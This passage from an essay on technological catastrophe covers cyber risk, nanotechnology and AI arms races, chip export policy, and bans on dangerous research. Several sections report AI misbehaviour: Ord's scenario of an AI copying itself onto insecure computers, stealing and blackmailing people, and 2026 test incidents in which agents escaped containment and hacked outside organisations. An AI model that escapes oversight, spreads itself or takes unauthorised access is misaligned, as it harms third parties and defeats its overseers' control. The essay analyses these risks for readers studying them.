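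The 2020 pandemic is the closest there has been to a test of the analogy in human bodies. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, about as fast as a software company fixes a flaw, but trials and manufacturing took most of the year. By the time Britain began mass vaccination in December, the official global death toll had passed 1.5 million. Kurzweil had anticipated part of this problem. He worried that regulation slows medical defences in a way it never slowed antivirus software, and that bioterrorists would ignore it. But even under lighter regulation, a vaccine would still have to be tested and given to billions of people.

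Remote repair has its own dangers, because any system that can send a fix to every computer at once can send a mistake or an attack in the same way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand. In 2020 hackers whom the American government linked to Russian intelligence hid their own code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and thousands of organisations installed it.

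Millions of computers run identical copies of the same program, so they all share its flaws. People, by contrast, differ genetically, and some usually survive even a terrible disease. Designing a pathogen to overcome that variety would be harder than writing a computer virus.

### Why the networks survived

In the same lecture, Kurzweil said that nobody had taken the internet down "for even a few seconds". That is true of the internet as a whole, but it is good evidence of strong defences only if somebody was seriously trying to destroy the network. Most attackers had reasons not to, since criminals need working networks to steal and collect ransoms, and governments use them to spy.

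*Gaming the Future* is a Foresight Institute book about cooperation and defence in a world with advanced AI, written by Mark Miller, a computer scientist, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, who runs the institute. They ask why civilisation is still standing when its software is so weak, and give two reasons. The first is that bringing down many different systems together would require many different flaws, and people skilled enough to find and exploit them are scarce. The second is that the states with enough skilled people, above all the United States, do not want to do it. Neither reason relies on strong defences, so on this account the networks would be in danger if flaws became easy to find or a capable state changed its mind.

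The book also explains why copying matters so much in software. A burglar has to spend time on each house, but an attacker with a working malicious program can reach each further victim with almost no extra effort, because the victims' own machines do the copying.

### Would a deadly threat meet a stronger response?

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill people, and argued that it supported his case. Because viruses are rarely deadly, he reasoned, more people are willing to release them and others take them less seriously. In a discussion printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he predicted that the response to lethal replicators would be "hundreds of times more intense".

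The pandemic partly supports Kurzweil's argument. Governments spent enormous sums, and scientists produced vaccines in under a year, when most earlier vaccines had taken many years. But an intense response begins only after somebody notices the danger, so it would come too late to stop the two-stage nanomachine attack he described.

He thought the vast majority of virus writers would not release something they expected to kill people, but if one release could be terminal, a single exception is enough.

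Authentium (2007), a security company, called it naive to believe that virus writers were harmless. It argued on its blog that criminal gangs had replaced the student hackers of the early 1990s and would sooner or later hold medical equipment and the control systems of infrastructure to ransom. Such attacks have since happened. In 2021 criminals forced the operator of the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast to shut it for several days. In 2024 a gang attacked a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospitals later concluded that a long wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death.

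Kurzweil accepted that software was becoming more dangerous as people came to depend on it. In 2005 he listed emergency call centres, intensive care monitors, aircraft, guided weapons and public utilities as systems that already ran on it. He expected the stakes to be far greater once software ran inside human bodies and controlled the nanomachines meant to protect the planet. This warning is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If nanotechnological defences run on software, they can be no more reliable than that software, and the reassurance he drew from the record of computer viruses would have to hold for much worse failures than any in that record.

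### The dangers transhumanist writers named

Joy's distinction between networks and matter was already weakening when he made it, because networks were beginning to control machines. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, copied itself only in software but caused physical damage. It spread from computer to computer until it found the equipment that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges, then changed the centrifuges' speed until many of them broke.

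*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, an earlier paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, uses Stuxnet as an example of how dangerous knowledge spreads. Stuxnet was among the most sophisticated malicious programs ever made. After experts published their analysis of it, less skilled attackers reused methods they could never have invented. The analysis also helped defenders, so the case is a fair test of Kurzweil's second premise.

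The same paper calls the American electricity grid the most urgent weakness. It cites estimates from the insurance market Lloyd's of up to $1 trillion in damage from an attack, and warns that repairs could take months or even years and leave several states without power. The Lloyd's figure does not cover deaths, but *Gaming the Future*, by the same three authors, adds that a long enough breakdown would cause mass starvation, since the present population cannot feed itself without systems that run on electricity. Such a disaster would probably not be existential in Bostrom's sense, because it would leave survivors, undamaged regions and the knowledge of how to rebuild. A cyberattack is more likely to lead to extinction indirectly, for example by causing a false warning of a nuclear attack.

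Drexler worried that a single programmer working alone might make a breakthrough of strategic importance. Software suits such a person much better than molecular engineering does, because it requires no laboratory and leaves nothing for an inspector to find. The history of AI has gone against his worry in one respect, since developing the strongest models has required computing centres that cost billions, although people can use the models without such a centre.

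An AI could also act through networks on its own behalf. *Gaming the Future* quotes a scenario by the philosopher Toby Ord in which an AI system hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more, then raises money by theft and recruits people by paying or blackmailing them. The book points out that human criminals already do each of these things. An AI would therefore need only persistence and a supply of badly protected computers to begin, not superhuman ability. The scenario combines the fear of replicators with the fear of a wrong goal, and unlike grey goo it needs no new physical technology. However, it assumes that the hijacked computers could run the AI, which is doubtful for large models that need specialised chips.

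### Secure computing as a defence

Peterson and colleagues treat cyberattacks as an early and limited form of the danger from AI. An AI more capable than people could carry out any cyberattack that people can, so a world safe from such AIs would also be safe from ordinary hackers. Confining the first such AI would not be enough, because knowledge of how to build others would spread, and everyone else's computers would have to withstand attacks from unconfined AIs.

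*Gaming the Future* argues that engineers have known most of what computer security requires since the 1960s and 1970s. On an ordinary computer, a program opened to sort a list runs with all of the user's permissions and could delete every file they own. In a "capability-based" system, the user gives the program access only to the list, so a flaw in the program or a malicious author can damage only the list. *Gaming the Future* gives the example of seL4, a small capability-based operating-system core. Its developers produced a machine-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires, and a team of professional attackers made no progress against it.

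A boundary that no program can cross is a stronger defence than the one in Kurzweil's analogy. Antivirus companies learned to recognise each new virus after it appeared, which works only if the first victims are few or can recover. An uncrossable boundary also stops attacks that nobody has thought of. Physical walls can't provide this protection, since a large enough force can break any of them.

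The paper describes several gaps in this defence. The proof assumes that the chip works as designed, but a manufacturer or government could have built a backdoor into it. The specification can also be wrong, and no boundary can stop a program from misusing access it legitimately needs. This last gap is growing because an AI agent that answers someone's email and pays their bills needs to be able to read their messages and spend their money.

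Among the obstacles, the paper stresses adoption most. Trillions of dollars' worth of software rests on insecure foundations, and few organisations will replace everything at once. The paper predicts that even a major breach would not change this, because frightened managers would spend more on the methods everyone already considered best practice. It proposes growing secure systems inside the existing ones until the old parts become unnecessary, much as personal computers grew up beside mainframes before displacing them. It compares this to earthquake codes, which make a city safer by requiring owners to strengthen buildings when they renovate. The comparison is apt, but such a process takes decades.

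### Attack and defence since 2025

*Gaming the Future* credited a shortage of skilled attackers with holding off disaster, but AI has since begun to remove that shortage. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty targets and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. If human labour limits how many attacks such a group can run, the same people could now run five to ten times as many. Claude was not fully reliable, and its output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work.

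In those cases people chose the targets. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that, during tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These intrusions fell far short of the takeover Ord imagined, but they show that a laboratory can lose control of where an agent acts while still testing it.

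The European Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In early December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The companies could face fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, and some argue that its research exemption protects this kind of testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

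Defenders have gained from AI as well. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing flaws it had found. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel had taken 20 person-years. Using AI to write proofs reduces the labor that kept proven software rare, and a valid proof remains valid as attackers improve. The proven properties are narrower than general security, though. For example, one proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for one type of processor cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

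In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, which had seemed to be among the strongest parts of computer security. *Gaming the Future* had described the separation that modern cryptography provides as close to perfect. The companies informed the American government, and said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks.

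Their choice goes against Kurzweil's rule about open knowledge, for much the same reason that he made an exception for influenza. Replacing a widely used cipher can take many years. If the cipher fails, an attacker can also read encrypted messages recorded earlier, and no update will make them secret again. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. That is a good reason to keep looking for replacements, but a weaker one for publishing a method of attack before they are in use.

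AI has probably helped attackers more than defenders so far. A criminal can use a better model the day it becomes available, while a hospital or an electricity company has to test a fix, install it and sometimes replace equipment. Proofs that software is correct may give defenders the larger gain in the long run, starting with new software, which its makers can check before anyone relies on it. The control systems of power stations and pipelines will be among the last to benefit, because their operators keep them for decades and can rarely switch them off.

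## Arms races between states

Governments have armies and more resources than criminals or stray programs. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned readers not to let the novelty of runaway machines distract them from "a more traditional danger", which was that states would use the new machines to fight, conquer and rule.

### The leading force

Drexler called whichever power first develops assemblers the "leading force". He expected a government or a group of allied governments to control it, because assemblers would matter so much in war. He also expected the leading force to gain its military advantage suddenly.

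One reason was that a handful of assemblers could copy themselves into an abundance within days, and could then make existing weapons out of far better materials with little new design work. Engineers could also design new weapons before the first assembler worked, since atoms are standard parts whose behaviour they already understand. Drexler called this "design-ahead" and thought it might produce programmable germs. Finally, automated engineering would speed up the development of both weapons and assemblers, especially if AI systems built better AI systems.

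During the Cold War, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance. Drexler wrote that with fast replicators or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

Whether he was right about the day depends on how fast the machines copy themselves. In his example they do it every 1,000 seconds. That allows 86 doublings in a day, and the leader would run out of raw materials long before the day was over. If each doubling took a month, a rival who started a day late would have only about 2 per cent fewer machines. Even with the fast machines, the lag is fatal only if the leader attacks during it, because a leader that has used up its materials stops growing and the rival catches up. Design-ahead is also open to some doubt, since new weapons seldom work the first time.

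### States that no longer need their people

Drexler thought nanomachines and AI would be better suited to governing a city than bombs, which can only destroy it. A government could fill the country with miniature listening devices and have AI systems follow every conversation, without employing half the population to spy on the other half. It could also cheaply tranquillise everyone.

Drexler argued that a state with assemblers and AI could also do without people, and so escape the need for workers and soldiers that has restrained even bad rulers. Assemblers would replace the people who make, move or grow things, and AI could replace engineers, administrators and even leaders. Genocide, which has been expensive and difficult to organise, would become easy. Drexler thought the outcome would depend on whether the state existed to serve its people or the reverse. A democracy would no longer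 need its citizens as taxpayers and bureaucrats, and they might welcome the change. A state that had evolved to exploit people might kill them. He found "some consolation" in the thought that a state able to enslave people biologically would probably kill them instead. He concluded that the democracies could not safely let an oppressive state take the lead.

The history Drexler relied on is ambiguous. Totalitarian governments killed millions of people in the twentieth century while they still needed workers, so the need for labour was a weak restraint. But those killings had other causes, which the end of human work would not by itself create. Oil states are a partial test, because several get most of their income from wells that employ few people. Their rulers have mostly bought citizens' loyalty rather than getting rid of them, but have seldom given them much say in government. These rulers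 still need soldiers and police, though, and the robots Drexler described would replace those too.

### Two kinds of instability

Drexler dismissed the possibility of a stable balance between such powers in a few sentences. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, gave the reasons at length in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a Foresight Institute conference. He took two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a side that surges ahead can gain a significant advantage, which gives each side a reason to outbuild the other. A crisis is unstable if whoever moves first, by mobilising, seizing territory or attacking, gains a significant advantage in the fighting.

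An arms race does not always give either side a reason to strike first. In the later Cold War the superpowers kept improving their missiles, but neither could expect to gain by firing first, because the other's submarines would survive to retaliate.

Gubrud thought self-copying factories virtually guaranteed an unstable arms race. If a factory can copy itself in fifteen minutes, a state that starts one generation late has half as many factories as its rival. A one-hour delay leaves it behind by 16 to 1, and a three-hour delay by 4,096 to 1. Since even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful surprise attack, no government could safely wait to find out why a rival was building up. The race would slow only when both sides began to run out of matter and energy, perhaps within hours. Gubrud admitted that early systems would be slower and need special facilities and materials, which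 would give governments more time.

The build-up would make a crisis unstable. Swarms of tiny sensors would fill the oceans, so submarines could no longer hide. The two sides' forces would be mixed in the sea and in orbit, and one side could secretly order all its machines to attack their nearest opponents at the same moment. The more machines there were, the closer together they would be, and the less time the victim would have to react. Nuclear weapons might deter an attack for a while, but machines could dig shelters for whole populations, and insect-sized devices could disable warheads where they stood. A nuclear power that feared this might respond by building many more warheads, perhaps millions.

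Gubrud argued that advanced AI, which he called "artificial general intelligence", could create most of the same dangers without assemblers. His paper was apparently the first to use that phrase in print. Reliance on people had limited arms production during the Cold War, he wrote, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. An economy that ran entirely without people could copy itself, though more slowly than assemblers could, and would mobilise without delay when ordered to. This argument has held up better than the paper's section on nanotechnology, although in 2026 people still build the factories, mines and power stations.

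### How fear alone can start a war

A small game shows how crisis instability works. Two states each choose to wait or strike. If both wait, each gets 10. If only one strikes, it gets 6, because it wins but suffers losses in the war, and the other gets 0. If both strike, each gets 3.

| | B waits | B strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A waits** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A strikes** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

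Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will strike. On average, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − q) to A, and striking is worth 6 × (1 − q) + 3 × q. Striking is better if

6 − 3q > 10 − 10q, which means q > 4/7.

So A should strike only if it thinks B is more than 57 per cent likely to strike. Now suppose new weapons make a surprise attack more decisive, so that striking first is worth 9. The condition becomes 9 − 6q > 10 − 10q, and the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

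State A may now attack because it suspects that B is frightened, and B may be frightened because it suspects the same of A, even though neither has become greedier or more hostile and peace is still the best result for both. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Missile submarines helped by making a first strike less disastrous for its target. If a state that waits can absorb an attack and hit back, and so end up with 3 instead of 0, striking first is never the better choice in this game, even when a successful first strike is worth 9. The transparent oceans Gubrud describes would remove that protection just as the gain from striking first increased.

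Bostrom used both of Gubrud's terms in 2002, but he defined crisis instability as "dominant incentives for striking first". In game theory, striking first is strictly dominant only if it is worth more than 10, so that A would attack even if it were certain that B would wait. War can start under much milder conditions. Bostrom added that defences against a lone terrorist's replicators would not remove the danger of an arms race between states. He also pointed out that the nuclear arms race happened even though people had predicted it.

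### Drexler's choice of strategy

Having rejected attempts to suppress research, Drexler considered three ways of going ahead.

The first was an all-out effort by the democracies alone. It would involve too many people for too many years to stay secret, so the Soviet leaders would find out. If the work was part of a secret military programme, their analysts would fear a decisive weapon, and the leaders might attack while they still could. In the game above, this corresponds to a state raising its estimate of q.

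A balance of power based on equal technology seemed to him "too much to hope for", because a day's lag could upset it.

He was more sympathetic to developing the technology jointly with the Soviet Union. He thought this might be easier than arms control, in which each side tries to hinder the other and twists the meanings of words. Engineers on a joint project have a common goal, share the language of mathematics and diagrams, and produce results that everyone can see. The two countries had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. Verifying an arms agreement on these technologies would also require very close cooperation, because each side's experts would have to inspect the other's laboratories constantly.

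But he did not think equality would make anyone safe. Two gunmen with drawn weapons are equal, but the one who shoots first survives. Joint development might give both sides terrible weapons but no defence, and it would do nothing about accidents or other countries.

So he proposed that the democracies, which he thought were already ahead, should keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because they might panic if they felt they could lose the race. They would use the time to develop active shields, his automated defences against replicators, while trying to threaten nobody. Their institutions should be as open as their mission allowed, with so much built-in inertia that even opponents would have some confidence in their aims. They should invite the Soviet Union to take part and avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. He thought opponents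 would then see no advantage in attacking.

### Could rivals trust the leader?

A Soviet reader had good reason not to rely on a democracy's promise. One chapter earlier, Drexler had predicted that if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt, the leading force would probably use its strength to make sure that "no opponents are allowed to catch up". His defences partly depended on this, because they would then face only what enemies could build in secret. He also wanted openness, but with secrecy about how the first assemblers were made. The next election could also replace the leaders who had made the promise.

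Early nuclear history gives him some support. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. But a lead can drive a rival to race even when it does the rival no harm. Soviet leaders did not rely on American restraint. They built a bomb as fast as they could and rejected an American plan for international control under which the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

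Gubrud doubted that anyone would get such a lead. Being first is very expensive, and technology gets cheaper to develop as the surrounding science improves, so countries that could not afford a Manhattan Project might still catch up soon afterwards. A leader would have a few years at most to decide whether to impose a world order that kept competitors down, and he doubted that elected politicians would dare to do it. But he thought rivals would still fear that a leader would impose such an order, and he called their fear "the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnic arms race". He wanted countries to open their territory to monitoring before a confrontation began, since a huge build-up is easier to see than a laboratory. Eventually, he wanted them to merge their defences into a single security system. He admitted that this would take unprecedented cooperation, and that monitoring agreements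 would tend to collapse in a serious crisis.

### A model of a race to AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, examined a race in which the danger comes from the machine itself and not from the winner's weapons. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and any team can go faster by skimping on safety. The model has five quantities:

- n, the number of teams
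- c, a team's capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ
- s, the safety level the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety)
- e, the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster)
- μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose

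s = μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. So the danger rises with enmity and with the number of teams, and falls as capability matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum (e = 1) and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
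| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this example, two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's take no risks, while the same teams with full information have a 42 per cent chance of disaster. Teams with this information have two reasons to gamble. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and when everyone's capability is public, a leader with a small lead cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

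More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. More information also usually increases the danger, but if enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, though knowing nothing is still safest.

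In the model, lower enmity always reduces the chance of disaster. With two fully informed teams and μ at 2, halving e cuts it from 42 to 23 per cent. The paper therefore recommends building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. A footnote adds that secrecy can get in the way of trust, which limits what anyone should conclude from the paper's result about information. The model describes rivals who have no agreement, but rivals who want one will need to inspect each other, as Drexler and Gubrud both saw, and inspection reveals how close the race is.

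The model also assumes that all the teams judge the danger correctly and that a disaster is equally bad for all of them. A team that underestimated the danger would take more risks than the formulas predict. The paper leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory, though some people during the Cold War expressed that preference about communism or capitalism.

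### Istvan and the race to own a superintelligence

Zoltan Istvan, the Transhumanist Party's candidate for US president in 2016, thought about the same race as one of the runners. He set out what he called the "AI Imperative" in March 2015, in Motherboard's *A Global Arms Race to Create a Superintelligent AI is Looming*:

1. With enough resources, people could probably build a superintelligent AI within 10 to 20 years.
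2. If its owners can control it, the first one will probably stay the strongest forever, because they can use it to undermine or control all the others.
3. The government that launches and controls it first will therefore almost certainly lead the most powerful nation in the world.

He saw four possible responses. The world could ban the technology, one country could build it first, a broad group of nations could build it together, or all nations could unite under one elected government and then build it. He liked the last idea but thought there was too little time for it, and he expected a race. He wanted the AI to "belong exclusively to America", though he hoped America would share the non-military benefits.

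Each step of Istvan's argument is a claim about the world that could be false, although he called the argument tautological. The second step assumes that the owners can control the machine. Armstrong and colleagues see the whole danger in the possibility that the owners can't, since winning the race they describe may bring disaster instead of a benefit. For Istvan, the only drawback of haste is the money it takes. He predicted that the American military would spend trillions of dollars on AI within ten years. Spending on AI did become vast, but most of the money came from private companies.

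In a later column, *What If One Country Achieves the Singularity First*, Istvan was less comfortable with the winner's power. He argued that the first person or group to merge with a superintelligence would do whatever was necessary to hold everyone else back, and wrote that he did not like any single group having so much power over others. Someone in Moscow or Beijing could object to an exclusively American AI for the same reason.

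### The United States and China

Drexler had imagined a rivalry between the democracies and the Soviet Union. By 2026 the rivalry was between the United States and China, and it was largely about computer chips. Training the strongest AI models takes enormous numbers of chips, and the best are American designs, especially Nvidia's.

American policy on exporting AI chips to China has gone back and forth. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted the exports in April 2025 and three months later let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to meet the export limits. That December, Ruwitch (2025), in *In the shadow of U.S. export controls*, reported that China's chip industry was hurrying to end its dependence on Western technology even as President Trump seemed ready to loosen the limits further. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly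 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that a US House committee found the government had approved those sales within six months. Some of the approved shipments were for companies that the Pentagon lists as allegedly backed by the Chinese military.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department changed course with a rule against Chinese companies using advanced chips through data centres in other countries. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that Trump was due to visit China that week and that officials were preparing for Chinese retaliation. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that, despite earlier controls, restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, the output of a large nuclear reactor, ended up in China, and they write that an "Intelligence War" has begun.

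Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two US policies. One would let Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies, and the other would enforce strict controls on chips, smuggling and remote access.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
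| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managed access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If China's chip industry succeeds, strict controls would leave the same fivefold gap by 2030 as managed access would if the industry fails. The controls therefore achieve much less if they push China into making its own chips, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues they do. Tao (2026), in the state-run *Global Times* article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes Chinese analysts who accept that the controls could restrict access to computing power but think demand for cheap AI services could speed up the move to Chinese chips.

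So far the race has been much slower than the one Drexler feared. Chinese models are some months behind, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. A one-day lag is evidently not fatal with current AI, since the contest continues. Chips and power stations take years to build, so neither side can expand its data centres quickly. Rhodium Group reports that AI cannot yet build its own successors without human help but may be close to doing so. It says the fundamental question is whether such AI would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects.

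An idea similar to Drexler's comfortable lead has also returned. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI to be improved more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that building the technology too fast was reckless, but that refusing to build it could leave it to authoritarian powers. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed principles for legislation and wrote that the size of the risks depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Rhodium Group points out that, on this view, the United States can slow down only if China does too, which is a reason for the strictest possible controls on chips. Drexler had the same difficulty, because the measures that would let the leader relax are the ones its rival has most reason to resent.

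### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

In 2018 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race was dangerous even if no race was under way, because it could discourage precautions and cooperation. The game and the model above suggest how this could happen. In the game, if a first strike is worth 9, two states that would have waited will strike if such talk raises each side's estimate of the chance of an attack from 20 to 30 per cent. In the race model, talk that makes a rival's success seem worse raises e, which can make teams less careful and never makes them more careful.

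States have entered arms races against rivals that were barely competing. The United States started its atomic bomb project largely because it feared a German bomb. Germany had given up any serious attempt to build one by 1942, and the United States tested its first bomb after Germany had surrendered. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States still went on to deploy about a thousand of its own, and the Soviet Union then built more to match.

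In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a related complaint about Amodei's essay. He asks what it means to lead in AI, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model turns into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and engineers also matter, and how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else, Bauschard sees no reason to assume the United States will still control it, especially since Amodei warns that AI could escape control.

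But Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter an attack. Chip smuggling and military interest in AI would continue even if everyone stopped using the word "race". Talk matters most when the facts are uncertain, because governments then have to act on what they believe about each other. The value of a lead in AI is one of these uncertain facts.

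The same talk makes it harder for anyone to slow down. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collected experts' views on commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made that September. Leavy (2026) published *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* two days later. An official in Beijing who reads that headline has reason to doubt that the Americans will slow down for long, and so has reason not to slow down either.

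## Giving up or banning the technologies

Bill Joy thought people could still prevent a race over genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He proposed relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, not seeking the knowledge behind them. He called this the only realistic alternative, partly because he had ruled out the others. He argued that leaving Earth would abandon most people and might not solve the problems of those who left, and he expected defensive shields to be at least as dangerous as the weapons they were meant to stop.

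### The lesson of the atomic bomb

In Joy's account, momentum kept the Manhattan Project going. It had begun out of fear of a German bomb, and when Germany surrendered, some of the physicists thought the work should perhaps stop. Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, argued for continuing so that the United Nations, which was about to be founded, would know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy found this reason strange and thought the work more likely continued because the first test was nearly ready.

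The chance to undo the decision passed quickly. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American plan for international control that had grown out of a scheme to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. By 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Joy concluded that people must give up a technology before it exists, because anyone can copy an idea, while uranium has to be mined and refined. He also saw one advantage over the 1940s, since no implacable enemy was forcing the pace, only habit, profit and the competitive need to know.

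Joy's best precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without asking for anything in return. Joy explains that developing such weapons would take enormous effort but others could then copy them easily, so the country that pioneered them would be helping its enemies. This is a serious answer to the claim that responsible countries must stay ahead, and it applies even more strongly to an assembler, which can copy itself. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 made this renunciation law for most of the world. Joy hoped that deep cuts in nuclear arsenals would follow and make relinquishment a habit.

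Joy did not think a ban would be easy to police. Inspectors would have to monitor computer networks as well as laboratories, on an unprecedented scale. Companies would have to reveal trade secrets in exchange for new legal protection, and scientists would need a code like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report violations. Joy accepted that people would lose some privacy and freedom. He also stated the principle that most damages his proposal, that a ban becomes harder to verify as forbidden work becomes harder to tell apart from permitted work. By his own account, the same research in these fields leads to both medicines and weapons.

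### Drexler on suppressing research

Drexler had considered and rejected bans fourteen years earlier. He took them in order of size:

1. If individual researchers refuse to do the work, others will do it.
2. If one country or alliance bans it, some other power takes the lead. Popular movements can stop research only where the people hold power, so the new leader would probably be a more repressive state.
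3. A worldwide treaty has no natural place to draw the line, because biochemistry leads to nanotechnology and computing leads to AI in small steps, each with medical, military and economic benefits. Nor could anyone verify it, since replicators are microscopic and software is intangible.
4. To suppress the work by force, one power would have to conquer rivals armed with nuclear weapons. Everyone would then have to trust the conqueror to hold back its own research and to watch the whole world for ever. If its attention lapsed, a threat could emerge in secret after it had prevented open work on defences.

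Drexler accepted some opposition to research. He wanted activists to press for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" while others prepared defences. He also thought unilateral nuclear disarmament made some sense, because people can still resist an enemy who has only bombs, but not one with assemblers and AI.

The United States lost little when it gave up germ weapons, which weakens Joy's use of that decision as a precedent. Germ weapons are slow and unpredictable in battle, and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If assemblers worked as Drexler expected, a country that gave them up would lose a decisive weapon and the most productive industry in history.

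His point about the lack of a clear dividing line is weaker, because lawmakers often set arbitrary thresholds on a continuous scale. Nuclear inspectors, for example, class uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent, although its physical properties do not change abruptly at that level. A threshold only has to be one that inspectors can check and governments will accept, so the case against a treaty rests mainly on the difficulty of verifying it.

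### Would a ban leave the work to the worst people?

Kurzweil argued that there was no single nanotechnology project to shut down, because many separate projects were making things smaller for their own reasons. If governments banned the whole field, he thought the work would go on underground, "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", and terrorists might end up with a monopoly on the deadliest expertise.

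Max More, writing for the Extropy Institute, called relinquishment both unworkable and unethical. He said that six billion people would not agree to give up technologies with such medical and military value, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are much easier to detect. He argued that coercion would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia", and reminded Joy that earlier attempts to limit knowledge had involved book burning and state control of science. His main ethical objection was that people would die waiting for cures.

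More also claimed that a partial ban would be worse than none, because only responsible people would obey it. Whether he is right depends on what the responsible people would otherwise be doing. Suppose there are eight careful laboratories, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and two reckless ones, each with a 5 per cent chance. The yearly risk from all ten is

1 − 0.99^8 × 0.95^2 ≈ 16.7 per cent.

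If a ban closes the careful laboratories and the reckless ones ignore it, the risk falls to 9.75 per cent. The ban increases the danger only if the careful laboratories were also protecting everyone else, for instance by developing vaccines, and losing that protection raises the risk from each reckless laboratory above about 8.7 per cent. More's claim therefore depends on how much protection the careful laboratories could provide.

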